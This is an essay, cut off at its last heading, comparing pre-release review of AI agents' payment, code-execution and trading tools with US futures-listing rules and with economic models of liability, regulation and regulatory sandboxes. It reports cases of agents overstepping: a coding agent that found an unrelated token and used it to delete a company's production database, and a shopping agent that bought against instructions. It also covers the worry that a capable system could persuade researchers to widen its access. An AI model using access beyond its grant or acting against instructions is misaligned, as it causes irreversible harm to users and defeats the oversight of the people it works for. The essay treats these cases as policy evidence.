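# Prior review of what AI agents may do: payments, code execution and market access compared with listing rules in finance

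## What it means to review an agent's tools before release

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions with little human supervision, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Agents now buy goods, run commands on company servers and place orders on the stock market. They can do this only if someone connects them to a payment account, a server or a broker, and a reviewer could check that connection before it goes live. It is an open question whether the law or anyone else should require such a check. The alternative is to let companies release agents with whatever powers they like and punish misuse afterwards. Financial regulators have long faced the same choice over new products, especially when a futures exchange wants to offer a new contract, so much of the evidence on both approaches comes from finance.

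There is no agreed line at which software becomes an agent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, use the word for systems that act independently towards complex goals under limited human oversight. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, treat it as a matter of degree. They consider a system more agentic when it pursues complex goals, copes with an open-ended environment, makes and revises its own plans, and acts directly instead of advising a person. Direct action matters most for prior review, because an agent can break into a network itself, whereas a chatbot's explanation of how to do so has no effect until a human follows it.

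A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding what Toner and colleagues call scaffolding, usually a simple program that writes prompts for the model and converts its output into a form other software accepts. If the model asks to open a web page, the scaffolding opens the page and includes its contents in the next prompt. This process repeats until the agent reaches its goal or gets stuck.

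An agent's tools determine what it can act on. A tool is a software interface that might let the agent search a database, send an email or charge a card. Many developers publish tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. In the standard's current text, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name and a machine-readable description, and tools are "model-controlled". An older version, Model Context Protocol (2024), explains that this means the model can find and call tools automatically, based on its understanding of the situation and the user's request. It also advises that a human should always be in the loop, but lets application developers decide what form that check takes.

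A permission is a rule that determines whether an agent may use a tool, on whose account and within what limits. It often takes the form of a token, a string of characters that a program presents as proof that someone has authorised it. Permission to use the same tool can be narrow (delete files in this test folder) or very wide (delete anything the company owns).

### Abilities and affordances

The idea of reviewing an agent's tools separately from its underlying model goes back to *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), written at Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI systems. The paper defines a system's "available affordances" as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that it has. A tool gives an agent an affordance, which is something its surroundings let it do, such as spend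 money, run code or place a trade, as distinct from the skill of the underlying model.

The framework sorts a system's abilities by how much they depend on affordances:

- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances at all.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. A model that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection is absolutely capable of browsing and not contextually capable of it.
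- Reachable capabilities add whatever the system could do after acquiring further affordances from where it stands. The authors' example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, where it can find a calculator.

The same model can be harmless with one set of tools and dangerous with another. Suppose a model can write a correct command for deleting a database. In a chat window, the command is text on a screen, and a person decides what to do with it. If the model is connected to a terminal that holds the password to a company's live database, the same command wipes out the company's records.

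Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capabilities and affordances as independent quantities, and argue that a rise in either calls for more auditing. They recommend auditing any proposed change in affordances, whether a new plugin, new scaffolding or a release to more people. They also suggest that advanced agents should have to ask a human before going on the internet, using money, starting new copies of themselves or running code.

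A system's capabilities and the tools it is given are no longer independent when the system is very capable. Even if its only tool is a terminal for talking to its researchers, it might persuade them to give it internet access. A short list of tools can therefore understate what a system can reach, which is a problem for any review that relies on the list.

### Paying, running code, trading

Payment is the first of three powers used as running examples from here on. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway. The user had approved the agent's access to the shop weeks earlier, and the token from that approval still allows a checkout. Only the company that runs the agent has the instruction not to buy, so the retailer sees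 a valid token and completes the sale.

AI agents have lost real money. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending business. When the *Wall Street Journal* hosted a version of the experiment, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues call the sums trivial and worry more about how easily customers manipulated the agent.

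Code execution has already produced a worse accident. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of a small software company called PocketOS. The deletion took nine seconds and a single API call to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had run into a credential problem during a routine task, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the founder, Jer Crane, who says the company had created that token only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete data.

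Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. The token had the broadest access Railway offers, and the process for creating tokens did not make the narrower choice obvious. Railway recovered the data. Its dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the API the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

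In the framework's terms, deleting the database was a reachable capability that nobody had meant to grant. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's intended tools would probably have approved it as an ordinary coding assistant. Railway's repair changed what the agent's environment allowed, without changing the model or the agent.

The third power is market access. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that the US broker Robinhood opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers in late September. A customer can type "Buy $200 of Ford stock" and the agent places the order, or have the agent run a strategy overnight. Before this launch, more than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through a more technical version of the service, and agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day.

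Roberts raises the possibility that many agents could move into or out of the same asset together, causing sharp price swings or a panic. An unwanted shirt costs the person who chose to use the agent, or the shop if it takes the shirt back, and the deleted database hurt PocketOS and its clients. A sudden fall in a share price, however, would also hurt investors who have never used an agent.

### Who could review, and what

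Four kinds of organization could review an agent's tools. One is the developer, which knows most about how the model and the agent behave but also earns money from releasing them. The "developer" is often several companies. Gardhouse and colleagues distinguish the firm that provides the model, the firm that builds a system on it and the firm that deploys the system, and argue that agents widen the gaps in what each knows.

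A tool registry is a public catalogue from which agents or their users install tools. Its operators can inspect a tool before listing it, but they cannot easily know which agent will later use it or what other tools that agent will have.

A payment network or an exchange has the practical power to refuse because the money or the order has to pass through it. However, it sees only part of the transaction. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. In the shirt dispute, likewise, the retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service each hold an accurate record of only their own part.

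The last candidate is a public regulator, which can compel disclosure and bind every firm at once. In the trading case, public scrutiny came after release. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers were questioning the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, about tools Robinhood had already launched. Robinhood extended them to all customers two months later. Sharkey and colleagues take no position on who should audit, but they want both outsiders and the developer's own staff to have the power to do so, partly because outsiders may find dangers that the developer misses.

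Any of these bodies could review the model, the agent or the tool grant. At Robinhood, the model is whichever OpenAI or Anthropic product the customer picks. The agent is that model plus Robinhood's software and instructions. The tool grant is the decision to let the agent trade from a dedicated account, under a spending limit if the customer sets one.

European rules provide an example of review at the level of the model. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and expressly not to AI systems built on them. The code still requires providers to examine a model's affordances, as well as its capabilities, as a source of risk, according to an analysis by CSET, the Georgetown University centre that hosted the workshop on agents. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI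 Act* (2024) lists access to tools among the grounds for classifying a model as posing systemic risk.

Reviewing the whole agent captures more, because prompts and stored documents change what a system can do. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model with no hacking skill that gains some when its instructions include the manual for a hacking program. But such a review goes out of date. In 2024 Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a specific book at a specific library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. A reviewer who judged agents by that result would have learned little about the agents that now trade shares.

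Reviewers of an agent's tools have the narrower task of working out the most that each connection would let the agent do, whatever the model attempts. If a connection gives access only to an account holding $200, they can do this without predicting the model's behaviour. The PocketOS case shows that their assessment is reliable only if they know what each token gives access to.

### From prior approval to later enforcement

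Prior review means any check required before a product or power may be used. Later enforcement means fines, lawsuits, suspension or withdrawal after a harm or a violation. Some regimes fall between the strictest prior review and pure later enforcement, and each would apply differently to a trading agent.

| Regime | What the provider does before release | When a trading agent could start |
|---|---|---|
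| Prior approval | Applies, with evidence | Only after the reviewer says yes |
| Self-certification | Files a statement that the product meets the rules | After filing, unless the regulator intervenes |
| Registration with notice | Identifies itself and says what it is releasing | Once the notice is in; nobody judges the product first |
| Free release with later enforcement | Nothing | At once, with penalties if it causes harm or breaks a rule |

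AI policy already has examples from much of this range. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a strong form of prior approval. Congress would ban AI from certain areas of government by default, and the president would have to submit a detailed plan, naming the permitted users and the guardrails, for Congress to vote on. The EU's AI Act is closer to self-certification because it lets some providers assess their own compliance. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), a study of the original proposal, called for stronger institutional safeguards around those internal checks. At the far end, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a framework for use after harm has occurred, which combines evidence about how an AI system operated with a map of the causal links between it and the people and organisations involved.

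All four regimes concern release. Many products also have a much later check, each time an agent tries to use a tool. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, the documentation for a feature of a software-development platform, describes such a check for agents already admitted to a project. An administrator sets each tool to one of three modes. "Always Allow" lets the tool run without approval, "Always Ask" pauses the agent until the user approves or rejects the action, and "Always Deny" hides the tool from the agent. By default, tools that only read information run freely, while those that write or delete need approval.

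When a user confirms an agent's action, they approve only that action by their own agent, and they can see the actual purchase or deletion on the screen. Prior review also happens before the agent acts, but the reviewer decides for every user at once, without knowing what any of them will ask for.

The per-action check also works only on actions that pass through it. The safeguards in Railway's dashboard didn't apply to the PocketOS agent because it used the programming interface directly. The two kinds of check can be combined. For example, a regulator might approve trading agents on condition that they always ask for confirmation before acting. Robinhood currently lets customers choose whether to require that confirmation.

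Finance is the natural comparison for agents because it has used every regime on the scale, sometimes for the same product. One example is the futures contract, an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat or a basket of shares, on a set future date at a price fixed now. Exchanges write the standard terms of these contracts and bring buyers and sellers together. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures exchanges, once had to approve each new contract but now lets exchanges certify most of them, so there is a record of similar products under both rules.

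## Economic theory: when to review first and when to punish later

The economics of accidents offers an account of why reviewing first might work better than punishing later, or the reverse. A firm can make harm less likely by spending money on care, but it will spend too little if other people bear the harm. Lawmakers can make the firm pay for harm after it happens, which is liability, or forbid it to operate until it has taken a required level of care, which economists in this field call regulation. An agency uses prior review to check that a firm has met such a requirement.

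### Four things that decide the choice

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation serves society better: whether firms or the authorities know more about the risk, whether a firm could pay for all the harm it might do, how likely anyone would be to sue, and what each system costs to run. A companion paper, Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, includes ability to pay and the chance of a suit in a short formula.

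Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident would do. Society does best if the firm minimises x + p(x) · h. But the firm loses only what a court takes from it. If the chance that someone sues is q, and the firm owns assets worth y, it will instead minimise

x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

where min{h, y} is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Liability produces the right amount of care if a suit is certain and the firm can cover the harm. Otherwise the firm takes too little.

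Regulation avoids this problem because the firm must take care whether or not anyone would sue. But in the model, each firm knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how that amount varies across firms, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best it can do is require the level of care that suits a firm of average risk, which makes safer firms spend too much on care and lets more dangerous firms spend too little. For example, a uniform $200 limit on purchases by agents would hamper an agent that buys office supplies and do little to protect a customer with $150 in the bank.

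Firms know more than the authorities about ordinary accidents, since no agency could know how likely a particular tree is to fall on a neighbour's garage. But Shavell thinks it plausible that an agency knows more about risks that take medical or ecological expertise to understand. An extended version of the model includes a danger that only the regulator can see, and the case for regulation is strongest when firms underrate that danger. The PocketOS accident is somewhat similar, since the threat of a lawsuit cannot make people guard against a danger they are unaware of. In that case, though, it was the cloud provider rather than a regulator that knew what the token could do.

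Inability to pay damages matters most when a small firm can do great harm, as in a hotel fire or a dam collapse. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Insurance doesn't automatically solve the problem, because someone with $10,000 has little reason to buy $100,000 of liability cover when $90,000 of the losses would otherwise fall on the victims. A tool in a public registry may come from a single programmer with no insurance.

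People don't sue if they can't tell who caused the harm, if it surfaces years later, or if each victim loses too little to justify a case, as with an unwanted $30 shirt. If a share price drops because thousands of agents sold at once, no single agent caused the fall. How often enforcers catch violations is an empirical question that the theory leaves open.

Liability costs less to administer than prior review because courts act only after harm has happened. An industry that takes proper care rarely ends up in court, but an agency has to check harmless products along with dangerous ones. Shavell left administrative cost out of the formula but regarded the saving as an underlying advantage of liability.

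The two approaches often work best together, as Shavell's numerical example illustrates. The harm each firm could do ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best uniform standard makes every firm spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than that standard if firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit, or have $70,000 and face a 65% chance. The standard does better if firms have $60,000 and face a 50% chance.

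Combining a standard with liability works better than either alone in the first two cases, and the best standard falls to $70 and $76. Most firms spend more than that anyway for fear of a suit. In the $60,000 case, liability adds nothing, and the best standard goes back up to $86.12. For AI agents, this suggests a modest entry requirement combined with liability, so that a firm that passed review would still have to pay for harm it caused.

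### An invented example

Suppose a payment tool has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and its maker can cut that chance to 0.2% by spending $50,000 on precautions. Expected harm then falls from $100,000 to $20,000. The precautions save society $80,000 and cost $50,000, so the firm should take them.

The firm has $1 million in assets and a 50% chance of having to pay if harm occurs. Without care, it expects to lose 1% × 50% × $1 million, or $5,000. With care, it expects to lose $1,000. Care would cost $50,000 and save the firm only $4,000, so the firm doesn't take it. The table shows what happens if its circumstances change.

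| Firm's assets | Chance of having to pay | Penalty | What care saves the firm | Does it take care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | Equal to the harm | $4,000 | No |
| $1 million | 100% | Equal to the harm | $8,000 | No |
| $1 million | 50% | Twice the harm | $4,000 | No |
| $10 million | 50% | Equal to the harm | $40,000 | No |
| $10 million | 100% | Equal to the harm | $80,000 | Yes |
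| $20 million | 50% | Twice the harm | $80,000 | Yes |

Neither the ability to pay in full nor certain detection is enough on its own to make a firm take care. Doubling the fine makes up for the 50% chance of escape only if the firm can pay $20 million. A larger fine has no effect on the firm with $1 million, which already stands to lose everything it owns. In general, the firm takes care only if the chance of having to pay, multiplied by the amount it would actually pay, exceeds $6.25 million.

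Now suppose a reviewer refuses to list the tool until the firm takes care. Society gains $30,000 minus the cost of the review, so the review is worthwhile only if it costs less than that, counting the reviewer's time, the firm's paperwork and whatever users lose while they wait. The limit is lower if the reviewer can't tell in advance which tools are dangerous. If one tool in ten is like this one and the rest are harmless, it takes ten reviews to gain $30,000, so each can cost at most $3,000.

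A tax on risk is another way to deal with the firm's small assets. A regulator could charge $100,000 to release the tool without care and $20,000 to release it with care. The firm can afford either, and would take care to save the $80,000. But the regulator has to estimate expected harm, whereas a court only has to measure harm that has occurred. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, therefore recommends using liability to the full and adding a tax only to make up for the chance that nobody sues.

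### When firms cannot predict the courts

Liability can lead a firm to take the wrong amount of care even if the firm is rich and certain to be sued. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, trace the problem to uncertainty under negligence, a rule that makes a firm pay only if it took less care than the court considers adequate. The firm must choose its level of care before it knows what the court will require.

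An earlier version under the same title, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), explains the mechanism. Extra care reduces both the expected cost of accidents and the chance that a court will find the firm negligent. A firm with a fairly good idea of the court's standard can greatly reduce that chance with a little extra care, so it tends to take too much. If it has almost no idea of the standard, a little extra care hardly changes that chance, and it takes too little. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as a field where firms could not predict the standard, and car accidents as one where they could. A firm releasing a payment agent is in a similar position to the genetic engineering firms if no court has yet ruled on how tight an agent's spending limit should be.

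A minimum safety standard helps by ruling out the most lenient verdicts, since no court will accept less care than the minimum. This raises a firm's chance of losing at any given level of care, so the firm takes more care. Because firms go beyond the minimum, the regulator should set it below the level of care that would be ideal for society. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment under the same title, found that the argument needs one further premise, which they describe as mild.

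The same reasoning counts against regulation when firms already take too much care for fear of a negligence verdict, because a minimum standard leads them to take even more. Kolstad and colleagues also assume that the agency makes no mistakes in setting or enforcing its standard.

### Learning before and after release

In the models so far, either the firm or the regulator has good information about the risk. With a new kind of product, perhaps nobody does, and the rules then also have to encourage people to find out how risky it is.

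Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model a firm that pays to test a product and may then release it, with more evidence arriving as people use it. Everyone sees the same evidence and forms the same estimate of the chance that the product is good for society. During testing, the firm abandons the product if the estimate falls too low and releases it if the estimate rises high enough. After release, bad news can lower the estimate so far that the product should come off the market. A firm left to itself earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so it releases the product at once and never withdraws it.

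Henry and colleagues compare three ways to correct this. One is liability, which charges the firm for as long as a bad product stays on sale. If the firm collects the whole benefit of a good product, making it pay the whole cost of a bad one gives the ideal result. But if a good product also benefits people who never pay the firm, full liability makes the firm too cautious, because it bears all the losses and receives only part of the gains.

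Another option is to let a regulator order a product's withdrawal. Even if this removes the product at the same point as liability would, it affects the firm's earlier decisions differently. Liability costs the firm more, which discourages testing. If tests are cheap, a firm that faces forced withdrawal may test for longer before release, because stronger evidence at the start delays that withdrawal.

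Under authorisation, the regulator decides on both release and withdrawal, while the firm still decides how much to test. The best policy depends on how much a good product benefits outsiders. If outsiders gain little, firms keep testing doubtful products for too long in the hope of approval. The regulator should then hold approval and withdrawal to the ideal standards and use liability to discourage the excess testing. If outsiders gain a lot, firms give up too early. The regulator should then drop liability and be more lenient about both approval and withdrawal than it would be if it controlled the testing itself, because the prospect of easier approval gives firms a reason to test at all.

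Henry and colleagues use a pandemic vaccine as an example of a product with large benefits for outsiders, and several governments did protect vaccine makers from liability during COVID-19. A shopping agent mostly benefits the customer who uses it, which would put it closer to ordinary consumer goods, for which the model relies more on liability. However, liability works only if the firm would have to pay, and the $1 million firm in the example above mostly would not.

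Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, ask whether a regulator should reopen a decision after seeing the results. Their leading case is Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which the US Federal Trade Commission approved in 2014, six years before suing Facebook for anti-competitive behaviour. In the model, nobody learns whether an activity is good or bad until it has begun. The regulator can either block it at the start or allow it, observe the effect and order the firm to undo it at some cost.

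Blocking an activity is right only if the regulator expects it to do net harm and undoing it would be expensive enough. In an invented example, an activity lasts two years and is equally likely to gain society $10 million a year or lose it $12 million a year. It would lose an average of $1 million a year if it ran for both years, but the regulator can stop it after the first year if it proves harmful. Allowing it then costs $1 million on average in the first year and gains $5 million on average in the second, minus half the cost of undoing it. Society comes out ahead if undoing it costs less than $8 million. The case for allowing the activity is stronger if the second period is longer or the possible outcomes are more spread out, because what the regulator learns in the first period is then worth more.

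If a regulator can review an activity again later, a firm that fears a reversal may never start it, even if the activity would on average be profitable and good for society. In that case the regulator can do better by committing not to review it again, or to intervene only if the harm is especially bad. Firms may also react by making an activity harder to undo. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook's integration of its platform with WhatsApp had this effect.

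The cost of undoing an agent's release may be low at first, since the provider can revoke a token, but it will rise as customers come to run their businesses through the agent.

### Limited trials

A regulator can also use a regulatory sandbox, in which a firm first tries out a product with a few users, under supervision and within set limits. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced sandboxes in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026). The theory concerns why a trial might work better than a tax or a fine, not what sandboxes have achieved in practice.

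The model has two periods, N identical households and one developer. Each user benefits from the product, but it harms every household, including those that don't use it, in proportion to the number of users. Nobody knows how serious the harm is. The developer is more optimistic about it than the regulator because they start from different beliefs, not because either has better information. The regulator can reverse a first-period release in the second period.

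If μ people use the product in the first period, the probability of learning something about the harm is

π(μ) = (μ/κ)^α if μ is less than κ, and 1 otherwise.

Here κ is the number of users that guarantees that a trial produces information, and α is a number below 1 that determines how informative a small trial is. Each additional user raises the chance of producing information by less than the one before. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, for example, a trial with 100 users has a 10% chance and one with 2,500 users has a 50% chance.

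The best policy has two stages. If each extra user's expected benefit exceeds the expected harm that user causes to everyone, the regulator allows full release immediately. Otherwise it caps the first period at

κ · min{(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), 1}

users, where Λ compares the future value of a better-informed decision with the net expected cost of one more user today. After the trial, the regulator either approves the product for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it.

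A tax equal to the harm done would work just as well if the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little tax and so releases too widely. The regulator could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. It can get the second-period decision right by taking either none or all of the developer's revenue. It still can't get the size of the trial right, because more optimistic developers run larger trials at any tax rate. The tax would have to depend on each developer's beliefs to correct this, but a developer asked to report its beliefs would pretend to be pessimistic, since pessimists pay less.

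A cap on users avoids this difficulty. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and so wants a trial at least as large as the cap. Each one therefore enrolls as many users as the cap allows, and the regulator gets the trial it wants without knowing what any developer believes.

This result applies to taxes at a flat rate per user. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax schedule with sudden jumps would match the cap if it confiscated the developer's revenue unless the trial was the right size. Such a tax is in practice a cap enforced by the tax office. They also report that Gans (2025) finds advance taxes can achieve the ideal outcome in a model without privately held beliefs.

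The case for a trial is stronger when developers have limited assets. If a developer never has to pay more than its revenue, taxes on realised harm fail even when everyone agrees about the risk, but the cap still works. Insurance may also be hard to get. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

The model's assumptions favour trials. It assumes that the first few users provide a lot of information and that a trial has no fixed cost, so some trial is always worth running, however dangerous the product looks. Guerreiro and colleagues note that with a fixed cost, it would be best neither to test nor to release some products.

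To calculate the cap, a regulator also needs to know how fast a trial produces information. According to Guerreiro and colleagues' summary, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) find that when regulators are unsure how firms learn, the best sandbox has a size limit that changes over time. For example, a payment agent might start with 1,000 customers and a limit of $50 each, and both numbers could rise as good results come in.

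Economic models also differ on whether people can learn about a technology's risks by waiting. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), people learn about the risk of disaster over time whether or not they adopt the technology, which is a reason to delay. Gans (2024) assumes that they learn by adopting it, and finds that this can justify faster adoption, provided they can reverse it. The PocketOS accident fits Gans's assumption better, since Railway changed its API only after an agent had exposed the weakness.

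### What the models assume away

These results assume that the reviewer is competent. Guerreiro and colleagues measure social welfare by the regulator's own beliefs, so a developer who is more optimistic than the regulator is mistaken by definition. If the developer is right, the cap keeps a good product from most of the people who want it, and their measure does not include this loss.

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, consider a less ideal regulator, which cares more about consumers than about firms' profits, has a limited budget and can't investigate a product until it is on the market. Left to itself, it investigates too much or bans too readily. Lawmakers can correct this by adjusting its budget, the fines it may impose and its power to ban products without proof of harm. But a regime that makes the regulator's decisions efficient leaves firms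 with no incentive to look for harms before release, because in most cases evidence of harm would only bring them a fine. Encouraging firms to investigate means accepting some worse decisions by the regulator. This trade-off is serious for AI agents because developers usually know most about how their products behave.

The case for trials also depends on being able to reverse a release. If a release can't be reversed, Guerreiro and colleagues' policy becomes a single decision to allow or forbid the product, based on its expected benefits and harms. A provider can usually take a tool away from an agent, but it may not be able to recover money the agent has already sent to a thief. Being able to withdraw a tool easily supports learning by release only if the harm done before then is tolerable.

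A small trial is informative in this model partly because harm grows in proportion to the number of users. That may be true of mistaken purchases, which mostly happen one at a time. It is less plausible for trading, where a trial with 1,000 agents would reveal little about what happens if millions of them sell the same share at the same time.

The learning models also cover only a single product that never changes. Figueroa and colleagues explicitly focus on products that firms can't easily modify once they discover a harm, such as asbestos and lead paint. By contrast, a developer can replace the model inside an agent overnight, and a user can connect a new tool, so the results of a trial may no longer apply by the time the regulator acts on them. On the other hand, a firm that discovers a problem can often repair the product, as Railway did, and none of these models includes repair as an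 alternative to withdrawal.

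## How a futures exchange gets a new contract listed

A futures contract consists entirely of its written terms, so a regulator can read the whole product before anyone trades it. The terms specify the goods, their quality, the quantity per contract, and where and when the seller must deliver. If the contract settles in cash instead, the terms explain how the exchange calculates the final price. Under a 1974 law, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had to judge the terms before trading could begin. Since 2000, the exchange that writes the terms has been mainly responsible for judging them.

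### How bad terms invite manipulation

Suppose a copper contract covers 25 tonnes, and the warehouses at the delivery point hold 10,000 tonnes of the right grade, enough to settle 400 contracts. A trader who has bought 600 contracts and insists on delivery can demand almost any price, because the sellers can't find enough copper to deliver. The exchange could make this harder by accepting more warehouses or more grades of copper, or by limiting how many contracts one trader may hold as delivery approaches.

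A contract settled in cash needs no warehouse, but it depends on a published price for the underlying goods. If only a few small deals determine that price, a trader can move it cheaply and profit from a much larger futures position. A competent reader can often spot such weaknesses in the contract's terms before trading starts.

### Approval by the regulator, 1974 to 1999

Before 1974, US law did not require an agency to approve every new futures contract. The law applied only to commodities that Congress had listed, according to the CFTC's *Revised Procedures for Listing New Contracts* (1999), the rule that made approval optional. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange was already trading livestock futures when Congress added livestock to the list in 1968. When an exchange changed the terms of a regulated contract, the CFTC's predecessor could strike down the change only after it took effect.

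In 1974 Congress created the CFTC and required exchanges to get its approval for each new contract. The exchange had to show that it met the legal conditions, most of which concerned manipulation and orderly delivery. A much broader condition was that trading in the contract must not be contrary to the public interest.

The CFTC read this as including what became known as the economic purpose test. It issued a guideline for applicants in 1975 and revised it several times. In the version titled *Economic and Public Interest Requirements for Contract Market Designation* (June 1999), the test is whether people can reasonably be expected to use the contract for hedging or price basing "on more than an occasional basis". A farmer hedges by selling wheat futures before the harvest to lock in a price. A grain merchant who quotes prices as so many cents above or below the futures price is using the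 contract for price basing. A contract useful only for betting would fail the test.

By 1999 an exchange had to supply evidence of economic purpose only if the CFTC asked for it. The standard application concentrated on the contract's design and contained:

- the contract's rules and a description of the cash market, where people buy and sell the goods themselves
- an explanation of how each main term, from the grade of the goods to the daily price limit, matched ordinary trade practice or why it differed (terms the CFTC had already approved in another contract needed no explanation)
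- for physical delivery, a numerical estimate of the deliverable supply in the months when it would be lowest
- for cash settlement, evidence that the settlement price was reliable, public, timely and hard to manipulate
- limits on the position any one speculator could hold.

The guideline set numerical standards for some of these. An exchange that calculated its settlement price by polling dealers had to poll at least four unrelated firms, or at least eight if the firms traded in the relevant markets for themselves. In the delivery month, a speculator could hold contracts for no more than a quarter of the estimated deliverable supply. For the invented copper contract, the limit would be 100 contracts, so at least five traders would have to act together to demand more copper than the warehouses held. The CFTC did not accept a low limit as a substitute for adequate supply, and preferred that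 exchanges widen their delivery terms.

Even the supply estimate required judgment. Pension funds and the Federal Reserve hold large quantities of US Treasury bonds, which they would sell only at distorted prices. CFTC staff therefore counted only half of the most recently issued bond as available for delivery, and a tenth of each of the two issued before it.

In 1997 the CFTC introduced a fast track for approving new contracts. Certain cash-settled futures and options were approved automatically after as few as ten days, and other contracts after 45 days, unless the CFTC notified the exchange otherwise. By mid-1999, 59 contracts had gone through the fast track and 55 through the ordinary procedure.

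### The debate of 1999

The exchanges wanted the approval requirement abolished. Representatives of four of them told Congress in 1999 that they needed to list contracts faster to compete with foreign exchanges. Daniel Rappaport, chairman of the New York Mercantile Exchange, testified that detailed review "provides marginal, if any value, and adds cost, uncertainty, and delay".

In July the CFTC proposed a two-year pilot as a compromise. An exchange could file a contract's terms one business day and start trading the next, but would have to apply for approval within 45 days. The exchanges objected that traders would avoid a contract whose terms the CFTC might still change. The Chicago Board of Trade had already tried labelling new terms in its soybean oil contract as awaiting approval. Some market users told the exchange that the label discouraged trading, and positions in the contract grew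 more slowly than it had expected. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model predicts this kind of deterrence.

The two sides also disagreed about what protects a market. The CFTC said in its proposal that "appropriate contract design is the best deterrent to market manipulation" and that approval ensured good design. The New York Board of Trade replied that surveillance was the better protection. It said approval might have been useful before exchanges had built surveillance systems, but no longer served any purpose. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange said it had a strong business interest in contracts that were hard to manipulate and already consulted commercial users when designing them.

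In November, the CFTC gave the exchanges most of what they wanted. It replaced the pilot with a permanent rule that let an exchange list a contract indefinitely on its own certification, filed by the close of business on the business day before trading began. The CFTC still regarded contract design as a key part of surveillance, but it accepted that exchanges had good commercial reasons to get the design right.

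The argument about foreign competition was weaker. The CFTC noted that foreign contracts had displaced few, if any, American ones, though it agreed that its rules shouldn't hold exchanges back unnecessarily. Neither side said how many bad designs the approval process had stopped, so the decision rested mostly on confidence in the exchanges and in the powers the CFTC would keep.

Those powers and conditions were substantial:

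- Only an exchange already approved for at least one contract in active use could certify others. A new exchange still had to go through a full review of its trading systems and its ability to police its members.
- An exchange could not certify a copy of a contract for which a rival was awaiting approval, or of one the CFTC was taking action against.
- An exchange could change the terms only for delivery months in which nobody yet held a position.
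- If a certification proved wrong, the CFTC could act against the exchange, but trades already made remained valid.
- The CFTC could still disapprove or alter a contract's terms, suspend an exchange's authority to offer it, and give orders in a market emergency.

The CFTC said it had rarely used its powers to intervene and expected that to continue. But it did use them in 1997, when it ordered changes to the delivery terms of the Chicago Board of Trade's corn and soybean futures, two long-established contracts.

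The rule that trades stay valid protects people who relied on the listing. It also limits the harm that later enforcement can undo. The CFTC can change a faulty contract or punish the exchange, but the losing side of a completed trade is still bound by that trade.

The National Grain and Feed Association had supported the pilot partly because industry groups could still comment during the approval that followed. The permanent rule removed that formal opportunity, although the CFTC promised to keep listening and the exchanges said they would consult. The CFTC would also generally stop considering whether a new contract's terms raised antitrust problems.

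Certification shortened the wait for an exchange more than it reduced the work, because the exchange still had to satisfy itself that the contract was lawful. The CFTC estimated 29 hours of paperwork for each filing, compared with 58 under the June guideline.

Congress made self-certification generally available in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000. An exchange still needs the CFTC's permission to operate, but it no longer needs approval for each contract. The act also abolished the economic purpose test. An exchange must now show that its contract is hard to manipulate, but in general it doesn't have to show that anyone needs the contract.

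### What an exchange files today

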